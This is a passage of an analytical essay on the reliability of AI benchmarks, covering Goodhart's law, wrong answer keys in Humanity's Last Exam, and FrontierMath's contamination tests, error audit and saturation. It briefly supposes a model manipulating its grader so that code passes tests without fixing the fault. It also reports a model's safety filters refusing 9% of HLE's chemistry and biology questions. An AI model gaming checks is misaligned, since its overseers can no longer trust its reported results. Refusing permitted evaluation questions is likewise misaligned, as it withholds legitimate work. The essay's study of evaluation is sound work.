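The 2024 paper calls Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between score and ability among top scorers falls to about zero, and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi object that correlation is only a first check, since what matters is how much of the goal is achieved. They define four outcomes by what happens to expected ability as the selection threshold keeps rising.

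| Outcome | Expected ability as the threshold rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Approaches its maximum, and score and ability stay correlated | Ability has a heavy tail and error a light one |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum, although the correlation falls to zero | Both are normal, and ability varies more than error |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Ability has a light tail, and error has a heavy tail unrelated to ability |
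| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Error has a heavy tail and is largest when ability is low |

The two papers therefore use "weak" and "strong" differently. When ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, the correlation among top scorers becomes negative, which counts as strong under the 2024 definitions. The same case is weak under the 2025 definitions because expected ability eventually returns to the average for all candidates, as if one had been picked at random, and that average is above the minimum.

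The strong outcome requires a particular relationship between ability and error. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, less able candidates tend to have larger errors, and stricter selection finds candidates with almost no ability. A benchmark would come closest to this if the developers of the weakest models were the most likely to train on leaked answers. The same tendency was harmless under normal distributions, or even made a lead more trustworthy, but a heavy tail allows a few weak models to gain far more from their errors than any strong model could gain from its ability.

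These results describe a limit in which selection becomes ever stricter, while a real leaderboard compares a few dozen models. Even if the outcome is benign in theory and the top models have all improved a great deal, someone choosing among them may be unable to tell the first from the fifth.

### Telling real gains from inflated ones

The benign case shows that a score can become less informative about which model is better even when the effort to raise it has also raised ability. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly note that when a teacher trains test-taking skills, a weaker correlation between the tests does not mean that the pupils are worse off. Strathern's sentence can obscure this distinction, because readers may take it to mean that a score becomes worthless as soon as developers aim for it.

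A developer that wants a higher FrontierMath score might train its model on thousands of new mathematics problems. If the model solves more of the benchmark because it has gotten better at mathematics, the target has worked as intended. Thomas and Uminsky criticize how much AI relies on metrics, but they don't want to abandon metrics either.

Real and inflated gains look the same on the benchmark itself. The most direct way to distinguish them is to test the model on new questions of the same kind that its developer has never seen. If a model gains 20 points on both the public questions and the new ones, it has become better at that kind of question. If it gains 20 points on the public questions but only 5 on the new ones, most of the increase depends on the particular questions in the public set. This comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, which evaluators can check by testing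 models trained before the public set appeared on both.

A smaller lead on the new questions does not by itself show that anything improper happened. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 5, a model that leads the average by 10 points should lead by about 8 on a fresh set, even if nobody cheated and the error was pure luck. Individual results would vary around that figure with a standard deviation of nearly 7 points, so a fall from 10 points to 2 in one model's lead is weak evidence. The evidence would be much stronger if leads shrank by far more than a fifth across many models, or mainly among models trained after the questions became public.

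New questions in the same format can't detect every kind of inflation. A model that has learned to eliminate implausible options will do well on any multiple-choice exam, including a secret one. To detect this, evaluators need to test the same ability in a different format, such as written answers. A gain that appears on both tests is more likely to be real, because they are less likely to have the same weaknesses.

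If a model may have manipulated its grader, examining its work may be more useful than adding another score. A person who reads the code change can see whether it fixes the fault or only passes the tests. More generally, Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics alongside qualitative accounts from the people affected. Several metrics are harder to game at once than one, though a developer can also train for a well-known set.

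A higher benchmark score may only partly reflect better ability. If a model's score rises by 20 points on the public questions and by 12 on equally hard new ones, the best estimate is that 12 points come from a better ability to answer such questions and 8 from exposure to the public set.

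## How Humanity's Last Exam came to include wrong answers

Comparing a model's scores on public and private questions works only if the answer keys are right, and many in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are wrong. Auditors have disputed between about 15% and 29% of the answers they examined, depending on the subject and on what they counted as an error. Many of these errors probably got in because the makers kept the exam hard by accepting only questions that leading models failed. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question can pass this filter.

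### The open call and the reviewers

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI invited experts to submit questions and offered $500,000 in prizes. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version published in *Nature*, reports contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Under the rules, questions had to be original and have a single clear answer that a quick web search would not find.

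Before a question reached a human reviewer, the makers' system gave it to four of the leading models at the time, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o compared the replies with the contributor's answer. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the makers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for instance by changing the number of options.

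The roughly 13,000 questions that passed went to reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields. One to three reviewers suggested improvements to each question, then the organizers and a group of trained reviewers chose the final set. But Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety acknowledge in their preprint that reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. The reviewers mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines.

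A full check, at one hour per question, would have taken one person more than six years of full-time work. Without that check, the answer key depended largely on the contributors, who could win a prize or authorship only with questions that the models failed.

The filter produced a hard exam. At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. These four models had been used to select the questions, so they had already failed nearly all of them once, and the exam's makers attribute the remaining correct answers to random variation and guessing. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were not used in the filter, did better on the text-only questions, scoring 8.5% and 13.4%. But Grok 2 was not used in the filter either and scored only 3.0%, so the low scores were not just a product of the selection.

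The makers did not expect the exam to stay hard for long. In their preprint, they wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. They left this forecast out of the *Nature* version, published in January 2026.

### Why a filter for hard questions favors wrong keys

Suppose that contributors submit 10,000 questions and that 5% of them, or 500, have wrong answer keys. Models fail 95% of these, because they can match a wrong key only by giving the same wrong answer as the contributor. They fail 20% of the 9,500 questions with correct keys. The filter then accepts 475 questions with wrong keys and 1,900 with correct ones, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 20%.

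Better models make the problem worse. If they fail only 10% of the sound questions, the filter accepts 950 of those along with the same 475 faulty ones, and the faulty share rises to 33%. In general, it is

wa / (wa + (1 − w)b)

where w is the share of submissions with wrong keys, a is the share of those that models fail, and b is the share of sound questions that models fail. As models improve, b falls and a stays close to 1.

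HLE's own numbers allow a rough estimate of the effect. About 19% of the attempts to submit a question passed the filter. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and models failed 95% of those, about 26% of the questions that passed would have wrong answers. Even a 3.5% rate of wrong keys would make the share 18%, so contributors could have been right more than 95% of the time and still have produced an exam with many errors. The real figures could be different, since some attempts may have been new versions of the same question and reviewers may have removed some faulty questions later.

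This is an example of regressional Goodhart, with model failure as the proxy for difficulty.

A later step may have had a similar effect. When the makers removed searchable questions, they considered only those that models answered correctly with web search but not without it. This check removed some sound questions, but it would rarely catch one whose answer key contradicted the published literature, because the grader would mark a model wrong for finding the correct answer.

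### Three audits

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse used one of its agents and independent experts to look for published evidence for or against the answers to 321 text-only questions and the reasoning behind them. They found directly conflicting evidence in peer-reviewed literature for 29% of the questions (±3.7 percentage points). About half of the answers had support, and about a fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

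One HLE question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson. Physicists first made it in 2002, a few atoms at a time, and calculations suggest that it would be a solid at room temperature. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, Metacelsus complained that the question writers seemed to have aimed for "gotchas" rather than depth. Filtering for questions that models get wrong lets trick questions through as easily as deep ones.

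The exam's makers ran two rounds of audits of their own. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full, and the question writers could reply to any criticism. After the first round, the makers searched the rest of the exam for similar problems, such as answers that depended on rounded numbers, and removed or revised those questions. From the second round, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. The preprint gives the sample size as 300 questions per round, while the *Nature* paper gives it as 200. The 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 300 questions and 5 with 200.

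In reply to FutureHouse, the makers also did a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%.

The most extensive audit came from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,500 questions in two stages. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its written solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, which helped to identify questions where the models consistently disagreed with the answer key. Internal experts then made the final decision and accepted 668 questions without changes.

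In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to faulty questions without changing what each question was meant to test. Models suggested other repairs, and experts chose or wrote the final version of each question. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 were uncertain, because the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to judge them, or could not agree.

| Audit | Questions examined | What counted against a question | Result |
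|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published evidence directly contradicts the answer or reasoning | 29% |
| The makers, whole exam | A sample of 200 or 300 | Experts still disagree after the author's reply | 15.4% |
| The makers, selected subjects | Biology, chemistry and health | The same | About 18% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | A fault in the question, answer or written solution | 46% revised, 28% uncertain |

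### Why the results differ

Part of the difference between FutureHouse's estimate and the makers' comes from how many experts must object before a question counts as disputed. When the makers required only one objection, their figure for biology, chemistry and health rose from 18% to 25%, close to the lower end of FutureHouse's range. The makers argue that several reviewers are necessary because one may know of an old paper or a basic concept that the others have missed.

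The two groups also used different standards of evidence. Some HLE questions draw on contributors' own experiments, so a literature search may find nothing that supports the correct answer. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible listed option, but the makers say outside reviewers looked for proof of an answer instead of comparing the options.

Both points are reasonable, but they don't fully resolve the problems with the questions. If an answer depends on unpublished experience, outsiders cannot easily check whether the contributor was right. A model may also sensibly give the answer found in the published literature and be marked wrong. A disputed answer key is a problem for anyone using HLE to measure scientific knowledge, even when its author has a good defense. HLE's makers say its disagreement rate is in line with those of other well-known benchmarks.

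The 46% of questions that Zhai and colleagues revised includes some where only the written solution was faulty, so it is not comparable with either of these error rates. A faulty solution does not affect scores because the grader never uses it. The 28% in the uncertain group were not necessarily faulty. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can more easily agree on an answer. Among the questions that failed the first stage, uncertain labels were especially common in engineering and the humanities.

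A better comparison uses the scores of leading models, which Zhai and colleagues tested on the text-only questions before and after revision. Average accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on the whole set and by 30 to 40 points on the questions where they had changed the problem or the answer. If the other questions contributed nothing to the gain, dividing the overall gain by the gain on the changed questions gives the share of questions that had changed. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, which gives about 26%. The result is also about 26% for four of the other six models in the results table, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

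About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore seem to have had a change that could affect scoring. This share is close to FutureHouse's result, which covered fewer subjects. The share with wrong answer keys is likely lower, because some changes only fixed notation or made the question clearer.

Some corrections are also debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a second model accepts or rejects it. Test-takers had to say how often the second model would accept the proposals if both models were the same. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because real hardware introduces small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but the original answer is defensible if the question is read as being about real machines.

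#### What happened to scores after the repairs

The revised scores also fit the explanation that the filter favored wrong answer keys. An easy question could get into the exam if its key was wrong, while a question with a correct key had to be hard, so models should do better on the repaired questions than on the rest. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions, and its overall results imply about 24% on the others. The other models' scores follow the same pattern, though the gap is smaller for the strongest models.

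Using models in the audit could have produced some of this pattern. If models helped identify errors and suggest repairs, the new answer keys may agree with models too often. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but does not remove it. A stricter test would compare the new keys with the work of experts who had not seen any model's answers.

The errors in HLE distorted models' scores more than their ranking. All seven models in the results table kept the same order after the revision, although some gaps narrowed. DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed Qwen3-Max-Thinking by 5.1 points on the original questions and by 1.8 on the revised ones.

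Wrong answer keys also made models look more overconfident. Models taking HLE give a confidence level with each answer, which is compared with how often they are right. If the key is wrong, a confident correct answer is scored as a confident mistake. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, a measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after revision. At launch, HLE's makers reported calibration errors above 70 for every model and took this as evidence that models failed to recognize their limits. Wrong keys can explain only part of that result, because models that scored below 10% would still have been far too confident even if a quarter of the keys were wrong.

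### Scores with and without tools

Tools such as web search can add about 20 points to an HLE score, which makes published scores hard to compare. Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE*, a page that collects scores, lists the model Kimi K2.5 at 31.5% without tools and 51.8% with them in February 2026. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* points out that people also often confusingly mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions.

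The table below shows high scores at different times. The first two scores without tools come from the makers, the third from Wizwand and the fourth from Hugo Bowne's page on the exam, which summarizes Anthropic's tests. The 59.0% figure comes from R&D World. Among the scores with tools, the first comes from There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, and the next three from AI Stats, a site that collects developers' results. The last comes from Anthropic.

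| Date | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 8.5%, DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | |
| Mid-2025 | 25.3%, GPT-5 | 44.4%, Grok 4 Heavy |
| February 2026 | 37.2%, Gemini 3 Pro | 53.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | 56.8%, Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | 59.0%, Claude Mythos 5 | 64.5%, Claude Mythos 5 |
| November 2026 | | 74.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 |

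The makers' forecast of 50% by the end of 2025 was close for models using tools. Grok 4 Heavy's 44.4% is the highest 2025 score in the directory, and several models had passed 50% by February 2026. Models without tools took a little longer, but Claude Mythos Preview had clearly passed 50% by April. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, leading models gained 30 points in one year.

Independent tests give similar but slightly lower results. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which covers 2,158 text-only questions and allows one attempt at each, ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so the order could easily be due to chance.

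Fable 5's score also includes answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which filled in when Fable 5's safety filters blocked some chemistry and biology questions. *The Batch* article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions and scored 53% with Opus 4.8 filling in. Part of the later rise to 55.5% may be due to the grader, because Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models on August 6 and said that scores rose slightly across the affected tests. A gain of two or three points on HLE can therefore come from a better model, chance, or a different grader.

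### The effective ceiling

Because some of HLE's answer keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%. HLE's makers refer to a "noise ceiling" that leading models will eventually reach but do not say where it is. The audits allow rough estimates of it.

A perfect solver would score about 85% if it lost all of the 15.4% of questions that the makers estimated to be faulty. Their audit covered only 200 questions, so sampling error puts the score between 80% and 90%. The revisions by Zhai and colleagues suggest a lower ceiling. They changed the problem or answer in roughly 26% of questions, and a perfect solver that lost all of these would score 74%. But some of these questions were usable before the changes, since Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on them, matched the original key 20% of the time. A perfect solver that did the same would score about 79%.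 This estimate would fall if some of the 689 uncertain questions are faulty, and rise if some of the corrections were too strict.

The 29% error rate FutureHouse reported should not be applied to the whole exam, because it covers only chemistry and biology, which make up about 18% of the questions. Errors at that rate in those subjects alone would lower the highest score possible with correct answers by about 5 percentage points.

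An effective ceiling of roughly 80% to 85% therefore seems plausible, though it could be a few points higher or lower. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% is already close to that range. The model missed about 645 of the 2,500 questions. If the makers' estimate is right and Fable 5.2 missed every disputed question, about 385 of its misses, or 60%, were on disputed questions and are a poor guide to what it doesn't know.

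A score well above the ceiling would be a warning sign, because a model would have to reproduce many of the answer key's mistakes to get it. That is unlikely unless the model has seen the key or shares the contributors' misconceptions. Evaluators can check by counting how often a model gives the old wrong answers to the questions corrected in HLE-Verified, then comparing the rate with that of models trained before HLE appeared. This check is especially useful for models with web access, which might find the answers online. Anthropic tried to prevent this for Claude Mythos Preview by blocking sites known to discuss the exam and marking answers that came from such sources as incorrect.

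HLE is not yet saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' definition, since it still separates the top models, with Fable 5.2 leading GPT-6 Astra by 17 points. Scores with tools barely changed between April and June 2026 but had risen by almost 10 points by November. However, the exam is less useful for measuring how much the leading model can still improve, because many of the questions it gets wrong may be faulty.

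The makers and others have responded by revising the exam. After the first release, the makers paid a bounty for reports of serious errors and checked each report, consulting the question's author when appropriate. They also accepted thousands of late submissions and used them to build a second private set. They have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to keep updating with corrections and new questions. They also toned down their description of the exam. In the preprint they present it as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind, while in the *Nature* paper they call it an expert-level benchmark and hope it will speed the move to more open-ended tests.

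In June 2026, the full exam made up 12% of the main index from Artificial Analysis (2026). HLE-Diamond has since replaced it and counts for 10%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Models get one attempt at each question and cannot use tools.

Because these versions differ, it is important to check which one a score refers to. GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on the original text-only questions and 43.3% on the revised set from Zhai and colleagues.

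## How FrontierMath went from under 2% to saturation

Epoch AI took more care over FrontierMath than HLE's creators took over theirs. Mathematicians reviewed every problem, and nearly all the problems stayed unpublished. But OpenAI owned the original problems and had most of the answers, and a 2026 audit found errors in 42% of the set. Even so, in 22 months models went from solving less than 2% of the benchmark to solving 40 of the 41 scored problems in its hardest part.

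### The problems and the four tiers

More than 60 mathematicians worked on the first set of problems. Besiroglu and colleagues describe how reviewers checked each one for mistakes, ambiguity and difficulty, and looked for shortcuts that would let a model reach the answer without the intended mathematics.

The original 300 problems fall into three tiers. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, compares Tier 1 to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 to advanced graduate work, and Tier 3 to the exploratory problems a doctoral student might meet early on. Epoch AI added the 50 problems of Tier 4 in July 2025. Their writers, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, typically spent several weeks on a small research project in their own field and then condensed the result into a single question.

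That last step is a compromise because mathematical research usually ends in a proof, which a simple program cannot mark. The answer to each problem instead had to be a number or other object that would be very hard to compute without the underlying mathematics. A model may still find the answer by working out small cases and assuming the pattern holds.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the test conditions. A model can reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time, and it submits its answer as a short program. It may use up to a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, but must answer once it reaches 660,000. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out before they had finished. Some of the improvement since 2024 therefore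 comes from more generous conditions.

### What mathematicians expected

When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, Fields Medalist Terence Tao thought that in the near term, the only people with much chance of solving its problems were experts in the relevant area, or someone like a graduate student in a related field working with an AI model and algebra software. Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medalist, had no idea how to solve the problems he looked at. Tao predicted that the Tier 3 problems would "resist AIs for several years" (Wolf, 2025).

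In interviews with Epoch AI, mathematicians also forecast AI's progress in research as a whole. Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in about ten years. He was wary of colleagues who named things AI could never do, and recalled chess players who had once been sure that computers would soon stop improving. Tao did not expect AI to do research unassisted within three or four years, although he thought full automation might be possible within a decade if someone invested on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

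Forecasts about Tier 4 were even more confident. Epoch AI suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Models solved every one within about 14 months, and henry notes that people have since quoted Epoch's line with some glee.

### OpenAI's ownership and access

When FrontierMath appeared, its problems seemed too hard for any developer's models. The first four versions of the paper did not mention OpenAI. The fifth, released on December 20, 2024, acknowledged the company's support. That same day, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 25%, much higher than Epoch AI's own later result.

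*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew wider attention to the funding in January 2025. It complained that contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and kept their problems out of email and online editors without knowing that OpenAI was paying for the work. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, replied that the institute had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

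Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any model on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the November launch, but it received an answer only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract had always allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them.

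OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, since outsiders could not check it and developers often train on test data without noticing. Others in the discussion worried that a developer with its own copy of a benchmark could run it on many small experimental models and keep whichever training methods raised the score. The benchmark would then influence development even if none of its problems entered the training data.

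The main safeguard, a held-out set, was unfinished in January 2025. Besiroglu described it as already in place, while Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the team was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score before running its own test.

### GPT-5.4 Pro on exposed and held-out problems

Epoch AI published a comparison of this kind in early 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Overall, the model scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. The table splits those scores by what OpenAI had access to.

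| | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems | What OpenAI had of the held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | The questions, without solutions |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | Nothing |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, scores were about 10 points higher on the exposed problems, as leaked answers would produce, with a standard error of 7.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point advantage on the held-out problems to a 25-point advantage on the exposed ones.

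That rules out wholesale memorization, because a model that had memorized the 237 solutions would have scored close to 100% on them. It is much weaker evidence against partial contamination. The table can't rule out that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 24 of the exposed problems only because it had seen their answers, which would have inflated its score on them by 10 points. For a 10-point gap to be statistically significant, the held-out set would have needed about 160 problems, three times as many as it had.

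In Tier 4 the model did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had never seen, solving 11 of 20 compared with 7 of the other 28. The simple formula puts this 30-point gap at 2.2 standard errors, which would normally pass as significant, but the formula is unreliable with counts this small. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar earlier result, in which five of the eight Tier 4 problems GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs in October 2025 were in the held-out set.

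Leaked answers cannot explain a higher score on unseen problems. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation is that the held-out part of Tier 4 is easier. An easier held-out part would also hide any benefit from exposure to the rest. The comparison in Tiers 1–3 is fairer because Epoch AI chose at random which solutions to withhold. Models from other companies would be a good control for both comparisons. Their developers had seen neither part, so any gap in their scores would have to come from difficulty or luck.

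Comparing scores on exposed and held-out problems cannot show whether OpenAI used FrontierMath to choose better training methods, because those methods would improve its models' results on both sets. Part of that improvement would be real mathematical ability, and part might be limited to questions in FrontierMath's style.

### The apparent limit in 2025

A few months before that test, much of FrontierMath seemed out of reach. The best single run on Tiers 1–3 had solved 29% of the problems. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Epoch AI asked how many a model could solve given many tries. Because guessing almost never works on FrontierMath, even one success in many runs suggests a problem is within a model's reach.

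Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private FrontierMath problems and analyzed the results. It did the same analysis on 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could also search the web.

| Number of runs | Solved at least once by GPT-5 | Solved at least once by ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | |

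GPT-5 solved more FrontierMath problems with repeated runs, but the gains shrank. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 points and the last added only 1.5, so Epoch AI estimated that the model would level off below 50%. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten problems drawn from those no model had solved, and it solved none of them. Earlier work on other benchmarks had suggested that each doubling adds about the same number of solved problems, in which case enough runs would eventually solve them all.

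Across the 127 runs Epoch AI had collected, models had solved 165 problems, or 57%. Most of these had been solved by more than one group of models, so combining different developers' models added little. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model had, probably because it could look up obscure results. Epoch AI allowed another 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for further runs of all the other models, which gave a limit of 70%. It then set aside 10% of the problems as possibly faulty and concluded that about 20% were beyond the models of the time.

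Epoch AI acknowledged that its estimate involved guesswork. Repeated runs cannot distinguish a problem the model can't solve from one it would very rarely solve. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step solution right half the time needs about 700 tries for an even chance of solving the problem once. The least well supported number in the calculation was the 10% allowance for errors.

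### Errors in 42% of the problems

Epoch AI had reason to think 10% was cautious. Before the launch, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20, and by October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. In January 2026 it found two faulty Tier 4 problems. The grader for one had rejected correct answers. The other had a mistake in the question, so Epoch AI corrected it and ran the stronger models on it again. GPT-5.2 Pro got both right, which accounted for about 4 percentage points of its score on the 48-problem test.

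The full extent of the errors came out that spring. OpenAI found more mistakes than expected while testing its models, henry reports, and Epoch AI began an independent audit. Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, then asked mathematicians to review each one. In May, it warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags seemed valid. It released the corrected version on June 12 and listed the changes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

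| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The audit found about eight times as many errors as the pre-launch reviews had suggested. FrontierMath's reviewers, unlike HLE's, were supposed to verify every answer, but they still missed a large share of the mistakes. A problem that takes a specialist days to solve also takes a long time to check, and a reviewer who follows the author's argument can easily accept the same wrong step. Having models attempt the problems independently made disagreements with the official answers easier to notice.

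#### How much of the limit lay in the test

About 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had errors. If private problems were faulty at the same rate as the rest, about 166 of the 290 were sound. Models had solved 165 by October 2025, but the similar totals don't prove that they had solved every sound problem or that wrong answers in the key were the only limit on their scores.

That would be true only if models could get no credit for faulty problems, but a faulty problem may still have been solvable. An author's argument can contain a mistake and still reach the right number. A model may also give the answer the author intended despite an error in the question. Other errors lowered models' scores. In one of the public sample problems, several models had correctly answered the printed question, which was not the one the author had intended.

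How much of the 70% limit the faulty problems explain depends on how many of them were impossible to get right. If half were, a perfect solver would have scored about 79%, and only 9% of the problems would have been beyond the models of 2025, instead of Epoch AI's 20%. If seven in ten were, a perfect solver would have scored 70%, and the faulty problems would explain the entire estimated limit.

The audit also suggests that some of the ten problems GPT-5 failed 100 more times were faulty. If errors had no effect on whether a model succeeded, about four of the ten would have been faulty. The number was probably higher because errors did cause failures, and a model that solves a problem correctly is marked wrong on every try if the answer key is wrong.

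#### Scores after the correction

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. Scores rose on the corrected version, and Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of the old version a few months before, but its scores and Fable 5's come from different versions of the test as well as different models. The repairs would have had their largest possible effect if no faulty problem could earn credit before June. GPT-5.4 Pro's 145 correct answers in Tiers 1–3 would then all have come from the roughly 166 sound problems, a success rate of 87%, the same as Fable 5's on the corrected set. Its 18 correct answers in Tier 4 would have come from about 30 sound problems, a success rate of 60%. The repairs could therefore account for the entire difference in Tiers 1–3, but they would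 leave a gap of about 28 points in Tier 4, most of which probably reflects a better model.

The audit's method could have favored models slightly. If the models flagged problems where their own answers disagreed with the answer key, they would have tended to miss errors they shared with the problem's author. The mathematicians' review could catch wrong corrections but not unflagged errors.

### Tier 4 becomes saturated

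The table lists high scores from the launch to September 2026. The launch figure predates the final set of problems, and the last two rows use the corrected version. The o4-mini result comes from Wolf, the Astra result from OpenAI and the rest from Epoch AI.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Under 2% | |
| July 2025 | o4-mini | | 6.3% |
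| October 2025 | GPT-5 (Tiers 1–3) and GPT-5 Pro (Tier 4) | 29% | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 97.6% |

Small differences in the Tier 4 column mean little. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of its two runs in October 2025, but not the same six. Fable 5's Tier 4 score is 87.8% in OpenAI's table and 90.2% in henry's article, a difference of one problem.

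GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems, including the last one that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. Epoch AI says models have now solved all of Tier 4, even though Astra missed one problem, because it counts a problem as solved if any model has solved it on any run.

A model could beat Astra by at most one problem on Tier 4, so the tier can hardly show that a model is ahead of Astra, but it can still show that one is well behind. In OpenAI's table, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 each solved 36 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and Claude Opus 5 solved 30. Astra's lead over the Fable models is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance, but its lead over Opus 5 is more than three standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index for these five models is about 0.18, which counts as low.

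### Whether the scores reflect real ability

Leaked solutions cannot account for most of this result. Anthropic had no access to the private problems, yet Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41. OpenAI had never seen 20 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. Epoch AI removed seven problems, all of them private, so at least 13 of those 20 remained. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it solved at least 12 that OpenAI had never seen, assuming OpenAI did not gain access to more problems during the correction.

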